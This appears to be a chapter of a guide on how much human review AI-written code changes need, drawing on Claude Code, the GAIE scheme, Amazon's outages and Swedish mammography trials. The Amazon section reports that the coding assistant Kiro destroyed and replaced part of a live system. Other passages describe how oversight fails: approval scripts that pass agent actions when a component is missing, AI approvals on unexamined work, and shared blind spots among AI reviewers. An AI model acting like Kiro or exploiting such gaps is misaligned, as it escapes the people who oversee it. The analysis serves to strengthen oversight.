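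Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second AI agent reviews the work in a fresh context. Each proposed change then goes through automated tests, an AI review in which several agents vote on each suspected bug, and a separate security review. Any unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier then rates the change's risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Once the change is merged, Anthropic's staff usually try it first, and it reaches customers gradually.

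Some files always need human review, however the classifier rates them. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the update installer, and the files that control automatic testing. The testing files are easy to forget, but a mistake in them could weaken every later check. Willison's notes from the summer of 2026 similarly record that the team still reviewed critical changes by hand and used automated review more for the product's "outer layers".

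Someone has to know which files belong on such a list. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. If so, the list is more likely to be missing a dangerous file.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more changes in total. So although the process improved per change, customers may have encountered as many faulty changes as before.

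The new process may not explain all of the improvement either. Anthropic released several stronger models during those months, and better models write fewer bugs. Reverts also capture only the faults that somebody noticed. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) describes a bot that rates the risk of each change at Duolingo, which makes language-learning software. It reports faster delivery without more defects, but this is also a company's account of its own system.

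paddo's main objection is that Claude does all the AI reviewing, so a blind spot in one reviewer is probably a blind spot in all of them. paddo's own logs contain 51 reviews in which a model from another company checked a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The figures are rough. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, and some of the bugs arrived after Claude's review. About a quarter of the second model's findings were also wrong. Still, the result fits the research on correlated errors, and an extra AI review costs so little that even a modest *d* would justify it.

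The lightest level is reasonable for Claude Code mostly because *L* is low. If a faulty change gets through, the team can switch it off quickly, often before most customers have it. The valve firm can withdraw a faulty program just as quickly, but it can't withdraw valves that clients have already bolted to their vessels. Even if the firm copied the whole process, it would still need a person to review every change that affects a relief area.

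### Putting the rule in a file

Anthropic now sells this kind of arrangement to other companies. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the beta launch on 24 November. Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each listed part of the codebase. A rule can also depend on the number of lines changed, who proposed the change, or an AI model's estimate of the risk. If several rules apply, the system uses the strictest one.

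A written policy has the advantage that people can argue about it before a deadline looms. It can also allow more than its author intended, and the documentation is frank about this:

- The author of a change can count as one of the required people. A rule that asks for one person may therefore involve no second reviewer, and a rule that asks for two may involve only one.
- If a rule asks for nobody, a change written by a bot can merge unseen.
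- A rule can let Claude approve a change without starting a review, so an approval may appear on work that nothing has examined.
- The check blocks a merge only if the company has also made it compulsory in GitHub, the service that hosts the code.

A firm should therefore specify a second reviewer by role, such as "someone other than the operator", instead of requiring a set number of reviewers. Anthropic also provides a trial mode that shows the results of applying the policy without enforcing them. The valve firm could test a draft policy on last month's changes to see how many of its known defects would have reached a second reviewer.

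Size is easy to measure, and a size limit in such a file makes sense as a reason for more review, because long changes are hard to read. It does not make sense as a reason for less review, because the tonne conversion is one line, and so was the change that would have locked users out of the service Anthropic described.

### Testing the GAIE algorithm

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, published in June 2026, describes GAIE, a review scheme for banks and other regulated businesses. GAIE classifies the task before the AI writes anything, whereas Meta's risk score requires a finished change. GAIE's three tiers range from human approval of both the plan and the release to no approval.

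GAIE rates each task on four things: whether it affects a function that the regulator says needs human oversight (a "strategic" function), how close it is to customers, whether the firm can reverse it, and how sensitive the data are. The algorithm then works through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the function is strategic, use the strictest tier.
2. If the task affects customers directly, use the middle tier.
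3. If it affects them indirectly and involves personal data, use the middle tier.
4. If it affects them indirectly and is irreversible, use the middle tier.
5. If confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold, use the strictest tier.
6. If a strategic function depends on the code, use the strictest tier for a direct link and the middle tier for a more distant one.
7. Otherwise, use the lightest tier.

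The paper states three theorems about this procedure. The theorem that every task gets exactly one tier is true. The other two are that raising any of the four risks never leads to lighter oversight, and that uncertain tasks always go to the strictest tier. Both are false for the algorithm as printed, because the confidence check comes fifth.

The algorithm can give a task that directly affects customers lighter oversight than a purely internal one, even when both have equally low confidence and neither is rated strategic. The internal task passes the first four steps, fails the confidence check and gets the strictest tier. The customer-facing task stops at step 2 with the middle tier, so the algorithm never checks its confidence. The same thing happens at step 6, where an internal task directly linked to a strategic function gets the strictest tier but a customer-facing one with the same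 link does not.

The paper's proof that higher risk never means lighter oversight relies on the rules running from strictest to lightest, but they don't. Checking confidence and direct links before customers would fix this. So would applying every rule and taking the strictest result, as Claude Approvals does, because the order would then not matter.

Reversibility and personal data count only when a task affects customers indirectly, which is another gap that reordering would not close. Suppose an agent writes an internal script that permanently deletes old staff records. If the function isn't strategic, nothing strategic depends on it, and confidence is high, the script gets the lightest tier and no person approves it. Yet the paper describes that tier as being for tasks where every risk is low.

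For the valve firm, the level of review would depend mostly on step 1. If its list of regulated functions includes relief sizing, the metric conversion gets the strictest tier. But if the operator describes the task as "add unit options to the input screen", the ratings might be wrong despite high confidence. The paper notes this danger, and no confidence threshold can prevent it. Someone other than the person who wants the task done should also describe it.

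GAIE estimates that its scheme preserves 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding without such controls, with a central figure of 91%. These figures are weighted averages based on assumed task shares and speeds. In the central case, 70% of tasks are in the lightest tier and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in the middle tier at 85%, and 10% are in the strictest at 55%. The paper makes clear that nobody has measured any of these in use. If a firm had half its tasks in the strictest tier and 20% in the middle one, the same speeds would give 74%. The model doesn't estimate how many defects the scheme would catch.

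The paper's advice on introducing the scheme is more useful. A firm should first run the classifier without acting on its ratings, and compare them with people's judgement. The comparison would probably reveal the confidence problem quickly, as long as it included some uncertain tasks that affect customers.

### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

GAIE does not include AI authorship among its criteria, because it applies only to code that AI writes. A firm that uses AI for only some of its work might treat AI use itself as a reason for stricter review. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had adopted such a rule.

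Amazon's shopping site had failed for some customers early that month, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. The newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* repeats the phrases "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", which the newspaper quoted from a briefing note.

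Amazon denied most of this. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company says it does not require senior sign-off for these changes. In its own statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

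Fortune (2026) reports that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon wanted to hide an embarrassing cause or someone had corrected a mistake.

Other outlets were less careful. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force, while Rogelberg described it as one of several measures the meeting would reportedly introduce. It would be inaccurate to cite Amazon as a company known to have this rule.

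Amazon and the Financial Times had already clashed in February, according to GeekWire, when the newspaper reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages in its cloud business and Amazon published a rebuttal. In one incident, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Amazon's coding assistant Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, which took a cost-reporting service offline in mainland China. Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access controls. It also told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but it supplied no data.

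### Is AI use a good trigger?

The case for such a trigger is strongest when a firm is new to AI. The firm has no record of how the tool fails, the operator may not fully understand code she didn't write, and her own check is prone to automation bias. All of this raises *p*. A rule based on AI use is also easy to explain and needs no risk model.

Using AI assistance as the trigger for review becomes less useful as AI use spreads. Suppose 1.2% of all changes at a firm contain a serious defect after the operator's check, and AI-assisted changes are twice as likely to contain one as other changes. If AI helps with 10% of the work, *p* for an AI-assisted change is about 2.2%, and the break-even loss for a $150 review with *d* at 0.3 falls from $41,700 for an average change to about $22,900. If AI helps with 90%, *p* is 1.26%, close to the average, and the break-even loss is still about $39,600.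 The trigger then sends nearly everything to a reviewer and barely helps locate defects.

Labels are also unreliable. Adams and colleagues note that people use AI help in changes that Meta's system counts as human-written. If labelling a change as AI-assisted means waiting a day for a senior engineer, some people will leave the label off. Amazon's wiki incident shows another weakness. By the company's account, no AI had written any code, so a rule about AI-written code would have missed it. A rule about AI-assisted changes might have caught it, but only if the engineer counted reading an AI's advice as assistance.

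Meta's default settings are stricter for people than for AI tools with a strong record. A person's change must be among the safest 5% to skip review before merging, while a change from one of these tools only has to be in the safest half. This is presumably because the tool does one narrow, well-tested job, while the person might be doing anything. If so, the task and the record matter more than whether the author is human.

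The rule that the Financial Times described applied only to less experienced engineers. That makes some sense, because a junior engineer may use AI to produce a change that they could not have written or judged alone, and a senior colleague has a better chance of seeing what is wrong. But senior engineers' time is scarce, so *c* is also higher, and a reviewer with 40 sign-offs waiting will start to skim.

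A firm can better separate risky work from routine work by answering more specific questions about AI before the work starts. Will the model write the tests as well as the code? Has anyone at the firm measured this model on this kind of calculation? Can the tool alter a live system without a person's approval? The last question covers the access controls that Amazon blamed in the Kiro case, which would have mattered just as much if a person had typed the command.

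To judge the consequences, the valve firm could also ask whether the change can alter a relief area and whether clients will act on the result before the firm can correct it. If the answer to either question is yes or uncertain, the change gets a second reviewer. If the model will also write the tests, or has not been used for this kind of calculation before, the reviewer must do a separate calculation. The firm could have seen before work began that the metric conversion met both conditions. New wording for a help page would have met neither, so the operator could have released it herself.

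## Signals that should escalate work during review

A review level set before work begins relies on guesses about how the work will go. Suppose the valve firm lets an operator release new wording for a help page on her own. The page lists the units the program accepts, and the AI model edits the conversion table as well as the text. The change can now alter a relief area, but it still gets the lightest review unless something raises that level. The firm therefore also needs triggers that escalate review based on what turns up during the work.

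### How many changes a trigger sends on

Of the 1,000 changes the operators passed, 12 are defective. Suppose a trigger flags 80% of the defective changes and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.6 | 98.8 | 108.4 |
| Not flagged | 2.4 | 889.2 | 891.6 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The second reviewer gets about 108 changes, about 10 of them defective, and about two defective changes go unflagged. Ten of every 11 flags are false alarms, but a flagged change is still about 33 times as likely to be defective as an unflagged one. If the reviewer finds 60% of the defects in the changes he reads, he finds about six among the flagged changes and would find about seven by reading all 1,000.

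A better trigger can't make up for a weak reviewer. If shared error cuts the reviewer's catch rate to 30%, he finds about three of the 12 defects, and a trigger that flagged all 12 would raise that only to an average of 3.6.

False alarms make up most of the workload, so halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would cut the queue from 108 changes to 59. Adding signals lengthens the queue. Seven signals that each flag 5% of sound changes for unrelated reasons would together flag 30%, or about 298 false alarms a month. At Anthropic's September peak of about 30,000 merged changes a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 300 a day. Reviewers may also stop expecting to find problems if ten of every 11 changes they check have none.

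Having a machine check flagged work first can save engineers' time. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a small decision model passes or escalates work by AI agents, and a larger model re-examines whatever it escalates. The small model flagged 91% to 95% of the cases where the researchers had planted errors. A false alarm takes up a call to the larger model instead of an engineer's hour, but the larger model may wrongly clear a real defect.

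### A failed or missing check

A failed test is the easiest signal to act on because it shows that the work breaks a stated criterion. Tests miss any mistake they share with the work, as happened with the valve program's test for tonnes. They also raise false alarms when the expected answer is out of date.

A check that never ran is easier to overlook than one that failed, because no failure is reported. Stephanie Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue meant to stop an AI agent from acting without a person's consent. An audit found that some of the scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. A firm should treat a missing result as a failure, and to notice that one is missing, it needs a list of the checks it expects for each kind of work.

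A check can also cover too little of the work. To save time, many software teams test only the parts of a program that a change affects. If the valve firm's conversion table feeds twelve programs but the tool tests only the one the operator edited, the results will look better because the tool checks less.

### Low stated confidence and the rule for abstaining

A model can pass a case to a person instead of answering when it is too likely to be wrong. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives Chow's rule as rejecting an answer when its expected loss is at least as large as the loss from rejecting it.

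*Answer or Abstain* (2026) prices an abstention at 1 and an error at *K*. If *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, answering costs *q* × *K* on average, so abstaining is the better choice when

*q* ≥ 1/*K*.

Suppose an escalation costs $150 and an escaped defect costs $15,000. Then *K* is 100, and the firm should escalate any change with at least a 1% chance of being defective. This assumes the reviewer finds every defect. If the reviewer finds only 60% of them, escalation saves less and the threshold rises to about 1.7%, the same threshold the *p* × *d* × *L* rule gives for a single change.

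Coverage and risk describe how such a rule performs. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the fraction of cases the system accepts, and risk as the average loss among them. In the example of 1,000 changes, coverage is 89%, and 0.27% of the accepted changes are defective. A stricter threshold usually lowers both figures. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) cites critics who want results reported at several thresholds instead of one, which would also help a firm choose its threshold.

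But nobody knows *q*. A model can state its confidence, such as "98% sure", but this figure is *calibrated* only if about 98% of the answers given with it are right. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) names reliance on calibration as a limitation of methods that use a model's own raw scores.

The firm can test calibration by comparing past confidence figures with what later checking found. These results are invented:

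| Stated confidence | Changes | Defects expected if calibrated | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 850 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 1 |

The model's confidence is about right at 99%, but low confidence is nearly useless as a trigger for escalation. Escalating all 150 changes below 99% would catch three of the 12 defects, while escalating 150 at random would catch about two. With so few defects, the firm would want several months of data before relying on either figure.

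As well as being calibrated, a useful trigger has to give defective work lower scores than sound work. A model that assigned 98.8% confidence to every change would be perfectly calibrated at this firm, but its scores would not help anyone find the 12 defects.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes low confidence as one of several triggers for human checkpoints, but also cites research on AI predictions of protein structures in which even high-confidence predictions contained errors that the scores did not reveal. The usefulness of a confidence figure also depends on what it refers to. "98% sure that the client will get the right relief area" would help the valve firm, but "98% sure that the tests will pass" would not.

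Later researchers replaced Chow's assumed probabilities with thresholds tested on past cases. Tan describes a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks a threshold to accept as many cases as possible while keeping their error rate below a target, with a stated level of confidence. A newer method, Learn then Test, does the same for other risks the user chooses. Tan also requires the system to accept a minimum share of work, so it cannot meet the target by escalating nearly everything.

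These guarantees depend on sampling assumptions. The Geifman and El-Yaniv method assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same population as future work. The guarantees also apply only to the configuration the firm tested, so a new model version needs a new calibration.

Showing that an error rate is low also takes a lot of data. Tan gives a rule of thumb that if *n* accepted cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The firm would need 300 thoroughly checked changes without a defect to claim a rate below 1%, and 1,000 to claim one below 0.3%. At the 0.27% rate in the example, 1,000 accepted changes would contain two or three defects on average. The firm would therefore probably fail that test even though its claim was true, and it would need a much larger sample to support the claim.

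### Reviewers who disagree

If two reviewers calculate different relief areas, at least one is wrong, and the firm can tell without knowing the right answer. This signal works only if the reviewers reach their answers separately, and it misses errors when both make the same mistake.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, used disagreement to choose which AI judgements physicians should examine. They reviewed treatment plans written by a medical AI system. They turned 16 cases into 48 scenarios, for example by changing a safety constraint, and wrote six requirements for each scenario before seeing the plan. Three AI models then judged separately whether each plan met its requirements.

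Two physicians reviewed a requirement if the AI judges found a clear gap, called for clinical review, disagreed, or failed to return a judgement. They reviewed high-priority safety requirements whatever the judges concluded. The two worked independently, and a third physician then examined the safety items and any disagreements.

The third physician saw the earlier opinions. That makes sense for resolving a dispute, but it means the third opinion was not independent. An engineering firm could have the third reviewer record an answer before reading the other two.

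The study also shows that AI models can agree with one another and still differ from a doctor, so escalating only the items they disagree on can miss a lot. Two physicians rated all 288 requirements without seeing the AI consensus, and each matched it on only about 40%. They matched each other on 67%, so some of the requirements were probably hard to interpret, and the researchers did not treat either physician's ratings as correct. Sending every important safety item to a person, whether or not the models disagree, guards against such misses.

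The choice of judges also affects how much work is escalated. In another part of the study, three AI judges checked whether 40 plans properly connected each treatment with its preconditions and fallbacks. One judge found all 40 complete, another 36 and the third 30. A firm that escalates whenever any judge objects will have a much longer queue than one that waits for a majority. When people examined ten branches of the plans that looked unresolved, they found a suitable next step in nine and a real omission in one.

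An AI's result can also be a reason to escalate work that human reviewers passed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This catches cases that both radiologists missed, which comparing their readings could not do.

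Competent reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently assessed 50 cancer cases, and the researchers kept the disagreements as findings instead of resolving them. An engineering firm must eventually decide whether to release the work, but it can still record the disagreement.

### Unfamiliar work and growing scope

A good record supports lighter review only for similar work. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, hundreds of clean service restarts do not show whether the same system can safely replace passwords and keys. The valve firm could escalate any task if its records contain no close match for the type of calculation, kind of fluid and AI model version.

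This signal detects work for which past reliability is poor evidence. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which features to compare. The tonne conversion resembled every unit conversion the firm had done, so it would have looked familiar. A job for a new client might look unfamiliar only because of the name on the drawings. The comparison should therefore focus on features that change the physics or the reliability of the evidence.

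Scope growth is easier to define. Before work starts, the operator lists what the change may touch. If the finished change touches anything else, as the help-page edit did, it goes to a second reviewer. During a long task, the firm should also compare the plan with the list, because rejecting an oversized change at the end wastes all the work built on it. Mo's proposal to stop an AI agent for review after a set number of computing hours or experiments is a rougher version of the same check.

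A list of permitted changes can be too broad to help, since an entry like "update the units" would permit almost anything. A change can also stay within the listed files and still affect programs that use them, and a series of permitted steps may together bypass a control. Jarmak's book reserves AI judges that follow a whole sequence of actions for this last problem, because exact rules are cheaper and more consistent where they are enough.

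### Heavy correction by the operator

An operator who has rewritten half of a model's output has good evidence that the model handles this kind of task badly, and the half she left alone may contain more mistakes. She has also become a co-author, so her acceptance is a weaker check.

Approval records can hide serious errors that reviewers correct before approving the work. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or the system it will run on. The approval rate is 100%, although the model would make serious errors if it worked alone. The operator should therefore record what the reviewer changed, and escalate the work if she corrected something like a conversion factor but not if she only renamed a variable.

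A lack of corrections is a much weaker signal than their presence, because it may reflect either good output or an operator who didn't look closely. Given the research on automation bias, the firm should not use it to lighten the review. Operators can also avoid escalation by asking the model to try again until they like the result, so discarded attempts should count as corrections, especially if the operator discarded them because the answer was wrong.

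### "I cannot judge this"

Reviewers should have a third choice besides approving and rejecting, such as the "Insufficient Information" option that oncologists had in *OpenMTB-Audit*. Choosing it reveals a gap in the reviewer's knowledge or in the evidence, which no automatic test of the work would measure.

When a reviewer cannot judge the work, the firm needs to know why. If he lacks information, the work should go back to the operator. If he lacks expertise, it needs a different reviewer. If he lacks time, someone has to move the deadline or reduce his queue. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator on AI decisions about people, calls for manageable caseloads as well as suitable qualifications.

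Reviewers probably decline cases too rarely. Access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in the experiments described earlier, and the company that reviewed the Miami footbridge stood to lose a contract by admitting it was not qualified. A few reviewers may decline too often, to avoid difficult work. The firm can detect this by comparing how often reviewers decline similar cases, but if it penalises them for declining, they will soon give only confident answers.

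### Would any signal have caught the short ton?

| Signal | Would it flag the tonne conversion? |
|---|---|
| Failed check | No. The model's test expected 2,000 pounds |
| Missing check | Yes, if the firm requires a separate calculation and nobody did one |
| Low stated confidence | Probably not. The model's summary was confidently worded |
| Disagreement | Yes, if someone sizes a vessel separately in tonnes |
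| Work unlike past work | Probably not. Unit conversions are routine |
| Scope growth | No. The change added only the units the client wanted |
| Heavy correction | No. The operator accepted the change |
| "I cannot judge this" | Only if the reviewer wonders which ton the client means |

The two most promising signals depend on a separate calculation, which the firm would have to require before the work began. Triggers during review can therefore add to the rules set in advance but can't replace them.

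### A randomised trial of one reader or two

The strongest evidence for using a risk signal to set the level of review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

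The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the standard group, and radiologists found more cancers in it (338 compared with 262). This would have been less impressive if more cancers had surfaced later, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

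| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the result met that standard.

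The trial can't isolate the effect of the tiers, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. The move to single reading presumably accounted for most of the reduction in work, while the marks may have accounted for many of the extra cancers found. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

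An engineering firm can copy several features of the procedure. The 342 examinations that the AI software failed to process got the standard reading, so a missing score never led to lighter review. A radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, or ask for new images if the quality was poor.

Other features do not carry over to engineering. A specialist read every examination, and 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 a year. The trial therefore supports moving from two reviewers to one for low-risk work, but not from one to none. The AI also had no part in producing the mammograms. A model that scores the risk of code written by itself or a similar model may miss the mistakes made in writing it.

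Screening is also unusually uniform. All the images came from one manufacturer's equipment and served one purpose, whereas a firm's calculations vary and its AI models change. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually revealed most of the cancers the readers had missed, but an undersized relief valve may go unnoticed for years. A fault in the valve program also affects every vessel the program sizes, whereas a missed cancer affects one patient.

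A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, reports that the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. This suggests that a firm needs to retest its thresholds when it upgrades its scoring model. The study also suggests caution about relying on the score, since both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

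Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, which would explain part of that gap. But the result also suggests that a risk score used as a trigger may be very good at flagging defects that people would find anyway and much worse at flagging the ones they miss. The firm should therefore measure how well its trigger works on defects that escaped earlier reviewers.

### What happens after a flag

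*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a flag as only a notification unless it comes with a named person to decide, the evidence behind it, the available decisions, a definite pause, and an event that lets the work resume. Otherwise, the flag may go unread or pass between teams while the work continues, or the work may stay stopped indefinitely.

The named person must be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow its scope or let it proceed, because someone who can only comment is responsible for work they can't control. The ICO similarly advises that human reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The firm also needs a deputy for absences, and if a deadline is missed, the case should go to the deputy instead of being approved automatically. Jarmak suggests testing the arrangement by sending a real rejection through it to see whether the work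 stops.

A person who receives only a risk score must either search for the problem from scratch or trust the score, and both are bad options. The message should include what is at stake, a question answerable in one line, the options, and the reason the system can't decide. For the help page, it might read: "This text change also alters the conversion table that twelve programs use. Should the table change go out, wait for a separate calculation, or be removed?" The message should also include the old and new tables and the test results.

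Jarmak would also include a recommendation, which saves time on routine questions. For serious cases, the firm should withhold the recommendation until the decider has recorded a view, as the same book suggests for risky approvals.

The rule must also define which work pauses. If the AI agent keeps building on the altered table while the question is pending, a rejection may come too late to undo the effects. If everything stops, one doubtful edit holds up unrelated work. The firm could block the release of all twelve programs that use the table but let other changes proceed. The approval should name the version it covers, so that nobody can use it to release a later edit.

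If the operator and the reviewer disagree, they should look for a calculation or test that can settle the question before asking anyone to choose between them. A majority vote is a bad way to determine a relief area, because two of three engineers may make the same mistake, such as believing that a tonne is 2,000 pounds. Voting makes more sense for matters of judgement. Wang and colleagues used it when experts wrote the standard for scoring treatment plans for 40 patients. Three or four experts reviewed each case, and the 116 questions they could not resolve went to three experts, who answered independently. If the three gave three different answers about missing information, the panel required someone to obtain it and allowed only lower-risk steps until then.

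Whoever decides on a flag should give reasons and record whether the flag was justified. These records let the valve firm calculate its false-alarm rate, but it must also check some unflagged work to estimate how many defects it misses.

Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than releasing unreviewed work. If a faulty version of the valve program is already in use, for example, the firm may need to withdraw it or send a correction before the usual reviewer is available. The firm should record who authorised the emergency bypass, why, what it covers, what evidence was available, and what follow-up is required. For the valve program, the follow-up might be a separate calculation by the next morning and a notice to every client who received the correction.

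Without such a record, people will tend to use the bypass whenever they are in a hurry. The record also lets the firm count bypasses. If engineers bypass a quarter of all escalations, either the triggers flag too much or too few people are available to respond, and the recorded reasons should help the firm work out which.

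## Sampling unescalated work and changing the level of review

The valve firm's triggers send about 108 of each month's 1,000 changes to a second reviewer. Only the operators check the other 892 or so, which contain about 2.4 defective changes. The second reviewer's findings therefore show how many of the 108 flags were false alarms, but not how many defects the triggers missed. If a trigger broke, the firm would see a shorter review queue and fewer reported defects, just as it would if the work had improved.

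The firm therefore has to review some changes that raised no flag, which also keeps reviewers in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" in industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, people lose the familiarity they need to handle the rare failures left to them. The book describes applying this to software review as an analogy.

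### What a random sample shows

Suppose the firm draws 50 of the 892 unflagged changes at random each month, and someone checks each one thoroughly. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective change is

1 − (1 − 2.4/892)^50 ≈ 13%.

The firm would wait about eight months, on average, to find one. The sample will be clean in most months, so the firm needs to know what it can conclude from a clean sample.

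If the true defect rate is *r*, the chance that *n* independent items are all sound is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The rule of thumb from Tan, 3/*n*, approximates this, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Items checked, all sound | 95% upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
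| 299 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One clean month therefore shows only that fewer than 5.8% of unflagged changes are defective, when the real figure is 0.27%. A clean year would lower the bound to 0.5%, but at the real defect rate the firm has only a 20% chance of one. If the year's 600 changes include one defect, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, or 0.8%.

A small sample is much better at detecting that the triggers have stopped working. If they no longer distinguished defective changes from sound ones, 1.2% of the unflagged changes would be defective. A sample of 50 would then include at least one defective change 45% of the time, and three months of samples would include one 84% of the time.

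The formula assumes that the checker finds every defect in the sample. If he finds only 60%, the bound for a clean month rises from 5.8% to 9.7%. It also assumes that the items are independent, and ten changes from the same faulty prompt give the firm little more information than one would. The firm can improve the checking by mixing the 50 sampled changes into the same queue as the 108 flagged ones, without marking which are which, so that the reviewer has no reason to skim the unflagged ones.

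### Sampling where the triggers are weak

Most changes in a random sample are unlikely to be wrong. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The book advises deliberately including categories where the triggers are likely to fail.

For the valve firm, an obvious category to sample more heavily is changes to a number where the AI model also wrote the tests, as with the short ton. Suppose 92 of the unflagged changes are of this kind and contain two defects, while the other 800 contain 0.4 on average. If the firm samples 40 of the 92 and 10 of the 800, it has a 68% chance of finding a defect, compared with 13% if it samples 50 drawn at random from all 892.

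The firm can't read the overall defect rate directly from this sample. If it finds one defect among the 40, dividing by 50 gives a rate of 2%, or 18 defective changes among the 892. But each of the 40 represents only 92/40 = 2.3 changes, while each of the 10 represents 80. The correct estimate is therefore 2.3 defective changes, or 0.26%. In general, if group *k* contains *N*ₖ of the *N* unflagged changes, and the firm finds *d*ₖ defects in a sample of *n*ₖ from that group, the estimated rate is

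Σ (*N*ₖ/*N*) × (*d*ₖ/*n*ₖ).

Because of the weighting, one defect among the 10 ordinary changes would add 80 to the month's estimate. If all 10 were clean, the firm could conclude only that fewer than 26% of their group are defective. The firm should combine many months before drawing conclusions about this larger group. It should still sample that group, because the suspect category reflects only what the firm already suspects.

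### Planting defects every month

Real defects are scarce, which limits both kinds of sampling. A firm can get more data by planting known defects among ordinary changes before the triggers run.

Suppose a coordinator plants 20 defective changes in a month. The triggers flag 16 of them, and the second reviewer finds 10 of those 16. In the same month, the reviewer finds six real defects. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, the number of real defects present is about

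real defects found × (planted ÷ planted defects found) = 6 × 20/10 = 12.

This suggests that six real defects escaped, an estimate the firm reached without reading any unflagged changes. Of the planted defects, the triggers missed four and the reviewer missed six, so the reviewer is the better place to start improving the process.

The estimate is rough because finding 10 of the 20 planted defects is compatible with a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%, which would put the number of real defects anywhere from 8 to 22. A worse problem is that planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. If real defects were only half as likely to be caught, there would be 24 of them, and 18 would have escaped.

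The firm's own past mistakes are the best source of realistic defects to plant. A version of the short-ton mistake, with a different unit and in a different program, would be a good test because the original got past an operator and her tests. The coordinator should keep inventing new defects, since people will tune the triggers to catch last year's. Planted defects can only represent mistakes that somebody has thought of, so the firm still needs random samples to find the others.

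### Twenty clean deployments

Sampling also gives a company evidence for changing the level of review. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, which describes the GAIE review scheme for regulated businesses, allows lighter review if at least 20 consecutive deployments have had no anomalies, the rejection rate is below 5%, and compliance staff approve.

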